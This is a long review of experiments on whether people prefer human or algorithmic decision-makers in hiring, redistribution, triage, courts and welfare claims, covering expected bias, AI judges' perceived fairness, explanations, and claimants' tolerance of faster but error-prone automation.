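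When the number of jobs is fixed, applicants can't all be right to expect an advantage, because a bias that raises one person's chance lowers someone else's. If all the gains and losses are the same size, *q* has to average one half across the applicants. So if most people in the first study preferred the human because they hoped to be favoured, some of them were too hopeful.

The table applies the model to the second study, keeping *p* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.2. The algorithm always offers 0.5.

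| What people knew about the human | Chance with the human | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Biased in their favour (q = 1) | 0.7 | 63% |
| Biased, direction unknown (q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 37% |
| Biased against them (q = 0) | 0.3 | 19% |

The model correctly predicts the order of the percentages but not their sizes. If people cared only about winning, all of them would choose the human in the first row and none would in the last. In the middle row they would have no reason to prefer either, so we might expect an even split instead of 63% for the AI.

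### Why most people chose the AI when the bias was uncertain

Risk aversion does not explain the 63%. An applicant either gets the job or does not, and an equal likelihood of facing a 0.7 or a 0.3 chance gives an overall chance of 0.5, the same as the program offers. But people may dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, and the participants were not told that *q* was one half. Some may have assumed it was lower, perhaps because they had experienced prejudice before.

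Others may value impartiality for its own sake. Let *f* be the chance of success that a person would give up to have an impartial judge. She chooses the algorithm whenever *f* is greater than *b(2q − 1)*. In the earlier example, where *q* was 0.7, she would choose it if she would give up more than 8 percentage points. When *q* is one half, choosing the algorithm doesn't lower her chance of success, so even a slight preference for impartiality is enough.

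This would explain why 37% chose the program over a human who was biased in their favour, and why the share rose to 63% when they did not know whom the bias favoured. If so, about a quarter of people want an impartial judge but would not give up a known advantage for one. That estimate is rough, since some participants may only have been reluctant to admit that they would benefit from an officer's prejudice about race or gender.

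Confidence may also explain why some people chose the program. It was described as picking "the best students", so an applicant who thought herself one of the best would expect more than an even chance from it and could choose it without caring about fairness. The study did not measure *q*, *f* or people's confidence in their own merits, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The model also cannot account for the 19% who chose a human biased against them. They may have wanted a human for other reasons or doubted that the program was as impartial as described.

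The third study was less artificial, because participants were given only a hint of the human's bias and no guarantee that the AI was impartial. The 318 participants imagined being a retail manager who had applied for a job at a department store. Some imagined working at a large, prestigious shop and being respected in their industry, while the others imagined working at a small, insignificant one and being looked down on. Participants listed three advantages or disadvantages of their current job for the application, then chose whether the department store's manager or an AI would interview them and decide on their application. Among participants with high status, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of those with low status.

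Expecting disrespect more than doubled the share of people who chose the AI, but most of the low-status group still chose the human. They also felt less qualified than the high-status group did. An impartial interviewer would presumably mark down a weak candidate too, so feeling unqualified is not a reason to switch to the AI. Those who chose the AI may have expected the manager to mark them down further out of prejudice, or may just have wanted to avoid an interview with someone who looked down on them. The low-status group did rate impartiality as more important to their choice, though the difference was modest (4.03 against 3.74 on a five-point scale).

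### A choice with money at stake

None of these choices had real consequences. In the *Ruled by robots* experiment (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), people chose who would redistribute money they had earned, and the possibility of bias did not affect their choice.

Participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired them up, showed each person both sets of earnings and asked whether a human or an algorithm should decide on a fair division. If the two disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted. Each person did this six times with different partners, and one randomly chosen division determined their pay.

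The human was a stranger who received a flat fee and was told to decide fairly. The algorithm relied on a survey that asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what they thought was fair in each situation. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of respondents would have left the tokens where they were and 22% would have split them equally. The algorithm therefore had a 76% chance of leaving the tokens where they were and a 22% chance of splitting them equally.

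To make bias possible, the researchers had everyone, including the human decision-makers, choose between two paintings at the start. Psychologists had already found that even a difference this trivial can lead people to favour their own group. In one version of the experiment, nobody saw anyone else's choice. In the other, participants could see whether the human decision-maker had chosen the same painting as they had, as their partner had, or as both.

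Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time when the paintings were secret and 64% when they were visible. The share was nearly the same whether the human had the participant's taste (63%) or the partner's (65%). Still, people had noticed the information, because those who could see the paintings rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point lower for fairness and satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

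The two sets of results are compatible if people thought a shared taste in paintings would hardly influence the human. In the model, *b* would then be close to zero, and *q* would not matter. Claudy and colleagues described an official with preferences about race, gender, age and class, a much larger bias. Participants in the money experiment also could not charm the human, who saw only their tokens and, in one version, their choice of painting. That may be why so many more of them chose the algorithm than in the imagined job application.

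But a negligible bias would have left people indifferent, and they chose the algorithm by nearly two to one. The algorithm combined the views of several hundred people, and participants may have trusted those combined views over a single stranger's idea of fairness. Chugunova and Luhan found no relation between people's attitude to risk and their choice, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were avoiding an eccentric individual. People did choose the human more often if they thought humans were better at making fair decisions, or that humans could easily be unbiased.

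One result suggests that some people wanted a favourable judge. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human, whereas those who had been luckier were not. Perhaps those who had earned more expected a human to respect that. If so, they were mistaken, because the human decision-makers divided all three kinds of tokens more equally than the algorithm did.

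People rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction, even after Chugunova and Luhan allowed for how the money was divided. Getting the kind of decision-maker they had chosen made no difference to their ratings. They most disliked divisions that followed no consistent principle, such as letting people keep what they had won by luck but not what they had earned by effort. They rated these divisions 1.4 points lower for fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. The algorithm made more of them (13% of its decisions, against 3% of the humans') because it decided on each kind of token separately. Part of its disadvantage therefore came from a design flaw that a programmer could fix, but the quarter-point gap remained after the researchers allowed for that too.

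### Who expects a human to be biased against them

If *q* matters, people who expect prejudice from officials should be more willing to accept an algorithm. Bigman, Yam and colleagues tested this during the Covid-19 pandemic in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (2021). Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and had to choose between two hospitals that were running low on supplies, one where a doctor decided which patients had priority and one where an algorithm did. Some participants first read about inequalities in Covid-19 deaths or infections.

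In the first study, 1,060 Black and White Americans chose between a doctor and an algorithm on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm). Those who read about inequality learned that Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its Covid-19 deaths, and that there was some evidence that white doctors under-diagnosed Black patients.

| Participants | Did not read about inequality | Read about inequality |
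|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White | 2.06 | 2.40 |

Without the reminder, Black and White participants were equally reluctant to choose the algorithm, so belonging to a group that suffers discrimination was evidently not enough to make people want one. The reminder affected Black participants about three times as much as White participants, but they still ended up only around the middle of the scale. White participants also became more willing to choose the algorithm, although the inequality did not threaten them, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

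Later studies found smaller effects. The fourth asked 860 people to pick one of the two hospitals, and this time the text mentioned unequal death rates without blaming doctors. With this reminder, the share choosing the algorithm rose from 19% to 26%. It rose from 21% to 33% among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants and from 17% to 20% among White participants, but the difference between these increases was within the range of chance, as it was in the third study. In both studies, the reminder's overall effect was no longer statistically significant when Bigman and colleagues added back the people they had excluded for failing attention checks or for other reasons.

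It is also unclear whether participants were reasoning about biased doctors. In a study with 416 students in Singapore, the text described migrant workers who had caught the virus in crowded dormitories. Reading it made students more favourable to a hospital algorithm, especially those who placed themselves lower on the social ladder, even though the algorithm would do nothing about dormitories. Reminders of inequality may weaken people's respect for authority in general. The third study found some evidence for this among Black participants, whose belief in doctors' authority fell slightly after the reminder, but the text in that study had mentioned biased doctors.

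Women's choice between an algorithm and a human evaluator depends on the human's gender. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, offered unemployed Americans a bonus of 50 cents if an evaluator rated their chances of finding work above those of another participant. Participants could choose an algorithm or a human research assistant as their evaluator. Among women, 66% chose the algorithm when the assistant was a man, compared with 39% when the assistant was a woman. Men leaned towards the algorithm in both cases, and the assistant's gender made no clear difference to their choice. The percentages are uncertain because the sample included only 76 women and 42 men.

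In a second study, people imagined applying for their dream job, and 46% of women chose the algorithm over a man while 25% chose it over a woman. The gap was smaller in the first round of data and could have been due to chance. The researchers then recruited another 200 people because they had fewer usable answers than planned. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, but the similar finding with real money makes this one more believable.

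In a third study, about promotion within a company, the gap was small and barely statistically significant. Women tended to think the algorithm was more objective than a male manager but slightly less objective than a female one. This difference could explain their preferences, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Most people in the second study preferred a human, as did people on average in the third, so a male evaluator weakened women's preference for humans but did not generally reverse it.

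Pethig and Kroenung either told participants to choose whichever evaluator would give them the best chance or paid them for a good rating. Their results therefore reflect expected advantage, and a woman who chose a female evaluator may have hoped for sympathy as much as for fairness. She could also be wrong about the algorithm. The questionnaire in the first study came from Austria's public employment service, whose algorithm predicted worse job prospects for women than for men with the same characteristics.

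### When a human from one's own group is available

Someone who wants to avoid a prejudiced official could choose a different official instead of an algorithm. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, showed 970 American adults pairs of imaginary reviewers who would check welfare applications for eligibility and completeness. The researchers randomly varied whether each reviewer was an official or an algorithm, the reviewer's level of training, and, for officials, race and gender. Each participant chose one reviewer from each of three pairs, and the researchers calculated how much each characteristic changed a reviewer's chance of being chosen.

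Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a human official than an algorithm. Black participants were also more than 10 points more likely to choose a Black official than an official of another race, while White participants showed no such preference for their own group. When Black participants had to choose between an official and an algorithm, they preferred a Black official to the algorithm but had no clear preference if the official was of another race. This comparison used only part of the data, so the study could have missed a modest preference either way.

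The result fits the model if Black participants thought that an official of their own race would be more likely to favour them, or less likely to be prejudiced against them. The researchers had predicted that participants would prefer the algorithm when no such official was available, but they only stopped preferring the human. An agency that wants the trust of minority claimants may therefore do better to hire more officials from their communities than to automate. Training mattered even more than race, as reviewers with five or six years of it were about 30 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with less than a year.

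Women in this study preferred female officials to male ones, but the official's gender made no difference when they chose between an official and an algorithm. This differs from Pethig and Kroenung's results, possibly because women expect more gender bias in hiring than in checking forms.

Gaozhao and colleagues also asked how well each reviewer would perform. People did not expect algorithms to apply the rules more consistently than officials, and they thought algorithms less likely to "apply equity". Participants in Claudy's first study had thought the AI more impartial, so not everyone shares that belief. The two studies also asked different questions, since "equity" can mean allowing for people's different circumstances, which a judge who treats everyone identically does not do.

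### Disagreement about what a fair algorithm is

People who all want an impartial algorithm may want different ones. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) had 1,193 Americans read about a program that recommended whom to interview for a job or whom to release on bail. Some read that it was equally likely to recommend similar people from any demographic group, which the researchers called "fair". Others read that it gave priority to groups historically discriminated against ("affirmative") or historically favoured ("discriminatory"). Participants did not see these labels. The rest read nothing about how it treated different groups.

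The equal-treatment program received the best ratings for fairness, trust, objectivity and support. People across the political spectrum liked it, as did both White and non-White participants. The program that favoured historically privileged groups received poor ratings. Participants disagreed mostly about the affirmative program.

In hiring, views of the affirmative program differed by politics. Liberals rated it about as highly as the program that treated everybody equally, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, views differed by race, with no clear difference by politics. Non-White participants thought the affirmative program fairer and more objective than White participants did, and they trusted and supported it more.

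Participants probably disagreed partly because they had different ideas about who has suffered discrimination. About 82% named racial minorities when asked which groups were historically marginalised, but liberals were more likely to do so than conservatives, and in the bail study White participants were less likely to than others. A preference for a group can seem like a correction to people who believe the group is still at a disadvantage, but like bias to people who don't.

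An agency that advertises its algorithm as impartial may therefore win broad agreement only if it leaves "impartial" undefined or defines it as equal treatment. Explaining past injustice may not increase support for other definitions. Lima and colleagues told some participants that employers or courts had long discriminated against certain groups, but this had no detectable effect on those participants' ratings of any of the programs.

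## Public attitudes to AI in bail, sentencing and civil disputes

People in a court case expect impartiality, but they also expect to put their side to somebody and to hear why they won or lost. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought this kind of participation, in which the parties present evidence and arguments to a judge, was the essence of adjudication. On his view, a hearing in front of a machine makes no sense if machines cannot respond to reasons. Anthony D'Amato, a human rights scholar, suggested in 1977 that ordinary people might see computers as more impartial than judges, because a computer would give the same result on the same facts whatever the litigant's race or wealth, unless someone programmed it to be biased. Chen and colleagues, who describe both views, ran two experiments to find out what Americans think.

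### How much less fair an AI judge seems

For the first study, in September 2020, the researchers recruited 1,710 people who matched the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Everyone read about a 25-year-old called John Smith, who lost in every story. In one, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudge on the lens. In another, he was in custody because police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and the court denied him bail. In the third, he had waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery and she had died of a heart attack. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received the maximum sentence of 15 years.

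The researchers randomly varied three features of each story:

- The judge was either a human or an algorithm.
- John either had a hearing or did not. With the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the story said that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.
- The reasoning was either "interpretable" or not. If it was, it followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had mattered and how different facts would have changed the result.

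Each participant read one of the 24 versions and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, participants rated procedures with a human judge 0.466 points fairer than those with an AI judge, although the stories described both as highly competent. The averages for each case are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Case | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
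| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The gap was somewhat wider in the sentencing case, where ten years in prison depended on a moral judgement, than in the case where $2,500 depended on a smudge, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The kind of case affected scores more than the kind of judge did, and the AI that sentenced John scored higher than the human who refused his refund. Readers may have thought that John deserved his refund and the robber his sentence, so this does not show that people would rather face an AI in a criminal court than a human arbitrator. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may also distrust private arbitration, which was used in the refund case.

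In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The gap was 0.578 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, compared with the average preference for humans of about a fifth that Zehnle and colleagues found across all kinds of decisions. Even so, many people gave the AI a higher fairness rating than others gave the human.

### What a hearing and a clear method add

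Earlier research on human judges found that people value a hearing because it may change the outcome and because it shows respect for them as members of the community. If only a person can show that respect, speaking to an AI should add little. But people also tend to treat computers socially. For example, they rate a computer more gently when they enter the rating on that same computer.

In the first study, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.297 points and interpretability raised them by 0.305, averaged over human and AI judges. If the effects simply add up, the difference from a human judge who offers neither is:

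difference = −0.466A + 0.297H + 0.305I

Here *A* is 1 for an AI judge, *H* is 1 if there is a hearing, and *I* is 1 if the decision is interpretable. Each is otherwise 0.

| What the procedure includes | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.466 |
| A hearing | +0.297 | −0.169 |
| An interpretable decision | +0.305 | −0.161 |
| Both | +0.602 | +0.136 |

On these figures, an AI with both features seems slightly fairer than a human with neither. In the second study, the estimates for the two are almost equal (−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.004), and Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they compared the two groups directly. They call this "algorithmic offsetting".

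But a human judge gains from the same improvements, so the AI is still 0.466 points behind whenever both follow the same procedure. A court that already holds hearings cannot use them to make up for replacing the judge. Switching from a human who holds hearings but reasons obscurely to an AI that holds hearings and reasons clearly would still lower the court's rating by 0.161 points (0.466 − 0.305).

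Offsetting therefore works best where the human procedure is poor, such as when an official decides from written documents alone. Chen and colleagues argue that AI might make hearings affordable in such cases. Their argument is reasonable for a court that can't afford more judges, though people would presumably think a hearing before a human fairer still.

The calculation also assumes that a hearing adds as much before an AI as before a human. In the first study, it added 0.47 points for the human and 0.13 for the AI, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers made the second study large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

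| Feature (second study) | Gain for a human judge | Gain for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| An interpretable decision | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Both were in the human's favour, so people may value a human hearing somewhat more, but they clearly saw some point in speaking to an AI. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the effect of a hearing on people who took in the story was probably larger than these figures.

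Interpretability can also do harm, because people who know how an algorithm decides may exploit it. Chen and colleagues imagine a robot judge that gives larger fines to drivers of flashy cars, because such drivers tend to speed. A reckless driver who knew this could paint her red car black and drive as fast as before. The problem arises when an algorithm relies on a proxy for what is legally relevant, as many risk scores do. If the robot judge used her actual speed, she could only reduce the fine by slowing down.

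### Why people thought the AI less fair

After rating the procedure, participants answered questions about how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether the judge understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had a good chance to argue his case. Chen and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through a particular belief. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, for example, people who thought the AI and the human equally accurate would rate them as equally fair.

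| Belief | Share of the gap it explains |
|---|---|
| How often the judge decides correctly | 29.3% |
| Whether the judge considered all relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Whether the judge understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John had a good opportunity to speak | 2.0% |

The researchers conclude that people care more about the quality of the AI's decisions than about its lack of human qualities such as empathy. They expect the gap to shrink, or even reverse, where people can see that an algorithm is more accurate. But people may be slow to believe it. The bail story described both the human and the algorithm as able to predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", and participants still thought the algorithm less accurate.

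The percentages are also less certain than the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned the judge but could not randomly assign beliefs, so they had to assume that nothing else influenced both a person's beliefs and fairness rating. They allowed for trust in legal authorities but acknowledge that they cannot verify the assumption. Participants rated fairness first, and some may have chosen their later answers to match that rating.

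Thoroughness is also hard to separate from the individual attention that mattered in Qin's meta-analysis. A reader who says the algorithm overlooked some facts may mean that it made a technical mistake or failed to treat John as an individual.

### Giving reasons for a particular decision

In Chen's experiments, a decision counted as interpretable if people could follow its method, even if John did not learn why he had lost. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested reasons for the decision itself, though in public administration rather than in court. They showed 4,250 Germans three official decisions, concerning an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course in psychology. Each decision letter either had an official's signature or stated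 that the decision was entirely automated.

The researchers wrote five versions of each letter. In the daycare case, they differed as follows:

- The letter refused the place and gave no reason.
- It added only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations.
- It gave the general rule, which was that places depend on the capacity of the daycare centres that the parent has chosen.
- It gave the rule and the cause of the refusal, which was that the chosen centres had no places left.
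- It gave the rule and said what would have changed the result. If the mother had considered centres further away, she could have had an offer.

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, both on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The estimates below combine the three cases and adjust for participants' age, gender, education and whether they had children.

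| Reason in the letter | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Individual reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, narrowing the gap between them by about two-thirds. Hearings and interpretability had no such effect in Chen's studies. Perhaps readers take a signature as a sign that somebody has looked at the case, but need an automated letter to mention the facts before they believe this.

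The result varied with the decision. With individual reasons, the gap in university admissions fell to less than 0.1 points. In the refugee case it was about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, though the study does not show that it was zero. In the daycare case, a clear gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points remained.

A reference to the "applicable regulations" contains no information about an applicant's case, but it also raised people's ratings of both human and automated decisions. When an official rejected the student, it raised ratings as much as individual reasons did. An authority that tested its letters only by asking whether people found them fair could therefore conclude that a stock phrase was good enough.

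The individual reasons in the experiment also had the advantage of being true, because the researchers had made up the cases. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that with some complex models it is practically impossible to say which facts caused a result. A system might then give a reason that sounds convincing but played no part in the decision. Chen and colleagues warn of such "faux explanations", and of long hearings that never change the outcome. Both could raise perceived fairness without improving any decisions.

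### Explanations and the intention to appeal

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin on what people would do after losing in court. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

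With an explanation, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and a measure of emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation, though both groups still leaned towards appealing on average.

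Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is compatible with Chen's finding that accuracy and thoroughness mattered most, because the two analyses explain different things. People may think an AI judge less fair mainly because they doubt its decisions, and still value an explanation mainly as a sign that the court takes them seriously. The Dublin experiment does not show that explanations close the gap with human judges, since all the rulings involved AI. Henning and Langenbach's results suggest that an explanation would also have helped a human judge.

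Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which appeals people give up. Explanations save everyone time and money if they mainly persuade people who lost for good reason, but they let more mistakes stand if they persuade people equally whether the ruling was right or wrong. The experiment could not show which happens, because the ruling was imaginary. Uncorrected mistakes are a serious concern in a system like Nevada's, where an appeal is one of the few ways to catch an error the referee has missed.

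### Disputes between people and disputes with institutions

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in all three of their cases, but John's opponent was always a company or the state. In *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable it would be for AI to decide a wider range of 46 legal disputes. They then used factor analysis to find which answers tended to go together.

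The disputes fell into two groups. Participants strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships. They were more willing to accept AI for disputes about institutions and procedures, though they usually still did not prefer it. A second study, with 596 people, found the same two groups.

This may explain why the type of case mattered little in the American experiments. A refund claim, a bail decision and a criminal sentence have very different stakes, but none involves a dispute within a family or between neighbours. The studies are only loosely comparable, because the Japanese one measured acceptability and the American one measured fairness, and attitudes may differ between the countries.

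In their second study, Fujita and Watamura also varied how emotionally involving and how typical the disputes were. Both features affected how acceptable people found AI, but the effects depended on the participant's gender, general trust and attitudes to AI. People's expectations of AI were the best predictor of their answers, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. A court that introduced AI only for routine procedural disputes would probably meet less resistance, but people with different expectations of AI would still disagree about its use in those disputes.

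### Race and trust in the courts

Racial bias is one of the main arguments on both sides of the debate about AI judges. Chen and colleagues accept that a biased algorithm might be unacceptable even if people thought it was fair. But they quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. That test is easy with an algorithm. The experiments did not address the issue, because the stories left out John's race and the researchers did not compare participants of different races.

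In Lima's and Bigman's experiments, any racial differences depended on how the algorithm treated different groups or on whether people had just read about inequality. Neither experiment suggests that minorities generally prefer AI judges.

If one group did favour AI more than another, its members might trust AI more or trust judges less. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* measures separately whether people think judges are fair and impartial and how much they trust AI tools in the justice system. The distinction matters because a defendant who distrusts judges may want an AI to replace the judge, but has little reason to welcome a tool that the judge can ignore.

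### Helping a judge or replacing one

Chen's experiments tested AI judges that decide alone, whereas the Dublin experiment tested a court that uses AI as an aid. Many courts already use AI as an aid. According to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, researchers at Northwestern University found that 60% of 112 US federal judges had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Most used it rarely, with 17% using it weekly and 5% daily. These figures don't measure how many judges let AI influence a ruling, since judicial work includes a lot of reading and writing.

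In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and reports. They observe that people are generally more supportive of AI when it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. A bail algorithm that decides alone would replace human judgement and might also threaten civil liberties. Biały and colleagues also find that trust in an institution can substitute for trust in its AI, so people who trust their courts may accept a tool they know nothing about.

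Americans are nevertheless wary of AI in court even when they are not asked about replacing judges. In a survey by the National Center for State Courts, reported in Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*, 51% thought AI would do courts more harm than good, because it would increase the risk of mistakes and reduce trust in decisions. Another 31% thought it would help courts work faster by reducing paperwork and backlogs. The remaining 18% did not know, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*.

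Those answers are hard to interpret, because someone could easily believe both that AI will speed up the courts and that it will cause more mistakes. The survey also followed news reports of lawyers and judges relying on evidence that AI had invented, so respondents may have been thinking of careless chatbot users rather than a system that sets bail.

### Whether a majority ever prefers the AI

None of these studies found that most people wanted an AI judge for court cases in general. Chen's fairness ratings don't measure how many people would choose an AI judge, but on average they favoured the human in all three cases. Fujita and Watamura's results are compatible with people accepting AI at least as readily as a human in a few procedural disputes, but these would be exceptions.

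Support for automation is easier to find outside court. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions to human ones in traffic control, university admissions and some law enforcement. Even these preferences are not stable, since people in their own experiment rated a university's decision as less fair when it was automated, unless the decision letter gave individual reasons.

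The clearest majority for algorithms comes from the *Ruled by robots* experiment, in which people chose the algorithm nearly two-thirds of the time to divide money that they and a partner had earned. This was a kind of dispute over real money, but there were no facts to argue about and no possibility of a hearing. It was more like a small claim in which both sides agree on what happened than a criminal trial.

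### How litigants may differ from people who read about them

The people who rated John Smith's judges had nothing at stake. The Dublin participants at least imagined that the ruling was against them, but they did not have to pay damages or go to prison. Real litigants could be harder to satisfy. A man who has spent months in jail may care much more than a reader does about whether anyone listened to him. He would also find out whether the AI misheard him or missed his point, whereas the stories told readers that it could judge his credibility. However, welfare claimants' preferences differed only modestly from other people's, so readers' answers may still be a fair guide.

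Litigants also know things about their cases that readers do not. A defendant may know that he would have returned for trial and that detaining him was therefore wrong, so he will not be impressed to hear that the judge is highly accurate. All the main experiments concerned people who lost or were refused something. Winners usually have less reason to demand an explanation, so the gap may be smaller among them.

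The American data also predate ChatGPT. Participants read about a computer that transcribed John's speech and passed it to an algorithm. A current language model could ask him questions, point out a gap in his evidence and answer his objections. This might make a hearing before an AI seem more worthwhile, or it might make the AI's mistakes more obvious.

The experiments measured opinions and intentions, not what people do after a ruling. Chen and colleagues worry that people who think AI judges are unfair will be less willing to obey the law, but they did not measure obedience. The Dublin researchers asked about appealing, but a real appeal takes time and money and has a deadline. To learn whether the fairness gap changes behaviour, a court could randomly assign some low-value disputes to an AI, with a human available on appeal, and record how often the losers pay or appeal.

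## Public attitudes to automated welfare decisions

Speed matters more in a benefits office than in most courtrooms, because an applicant may have no other income while waiting. A program can decide faster than an official, but if it also makes more mistakes, some people get help sooner and others who are entitled to it get none. Dong and colleagues asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how they would weigh faster decisions against more mistakes.

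### How many wrongful refusals a faster decision is worth

In the first study, in February 2022, 987 Americans compared public servants, who took eight weeks on average to decide a claim, with AI programs that were one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30% more claims. Participants rated each of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 to 100, with higher ratings favouring the AI program. About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought claimants or non-claimants would.

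Suppose that a person's rating of the program rises by *b* points for each week it saves and falls by *c* points for each extra percentage point of wrongful refusals. The two effects cancel out when:

extra wrongful refusals per week saved = b ÷ c

For Americans answering for themselves, this ratio was 2.4. If 1,000 people with valid claims all got an answer a week sooner but the program wrongly refused 24 more of them, the average participant would like the program as much as before.

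The second study, in September 2022, asked 1,462 people about Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. The ratio was 5, which makes the British seem twice as tolerant of mistakes, but the difference almost disappears when the gain in speed is measured as a share of the wait. Officials in the British version took four weeks instead of eight, so a week was a quarter of the wait rather than an eighth.

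| Study | Usual wait | Extra wrongful refusals accepted for a week saved | For 1% of the wait saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 8 weeks | 2.4 points | 0.19 points |
| Britain, September 2022 | 4 weeks | 5 points | 0.20 points |
| US, December 2024 | 40 working days | about 2.5 points | 0.2 points |

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, with speed and errors given as percentages. The study described errors a little differently, as an increase over the officials' 30% rate, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, people seem to have judged the time saved relative to the wait they would otherwise face. An agency that decides claims in two weeks could not assume that its public would accept an error rate 2.4 or 5 percentage points higher to save a week.

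The ratio also doesn't show whether people want an AI program at all. When the British participants considered a program exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, their average rating was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. The program needed some advantage for the average to reach the midpoint.

### What claimants want and what others think they want

Claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to let AI make welfare decisions, by an average of 5.7 points in Britain and 5.9 in the United States. The American gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points and was widest when the AI was only slightly faster and made only slightly more mistakes.

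In the third study, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones waiting for money. They gave errors only 9% less weight, so they wanted a larger gain in speed in return for the same increase in errors. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, though the study does not identify what these are.

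Non-claimants were poor at predicting what claimants would say. In the first study, they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points, about the size of the actual gap between the two groups. Non-claimants must therefore have expected claimants to feel much as they did themselves.

In Britain, the researchers paid participants three pence for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence in all. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. The real gap between the groups was 5.7 points, so they had allowed for only about a quarter of it. A bigger reward might have made them try harder. Dong and colleagues found no evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon.

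British claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. American claimants' predictions were off by 4.8 points, but that estimate comes from fewer than a hundred claimants. The British result is also stronger because the researchers registered their prediction in advance. An earlier draft, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), describes the American analyses as exploratory because the researchers had not registered a prediction for them.

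### When most people support what most claimants oppose

Because claimants are a minority, a poll can hide their objections. Suppose that 20% of the public are claimants and that a proposal to automate benefit decisions has the support of 60% of non-claimants but only 30% of claimants. These figures are invented for illustration. Support among the whole public is then:

(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 48% + 6% = 54%

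The government could truthfully announce that most people supported the proposal, although 70% of the claimants subject to it objected. If 62.5% of non-claimants, who make up 80% of the public, supported it, half the public would be in favour even if every claimant objected (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%).

The gap in this example is much wider than Dong's results suggest. A small gap can also put the majority on the opposite side from claimants, but only when opinion is almost evenly divided. For example, if support were 53% among non-claimants and 47% among claimants, overall support would be 51.8%. A gap that small would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll, because a survey of 1,000 people would include about 200 claimants, and the margin of error for a group that size is about 7 percentage points.

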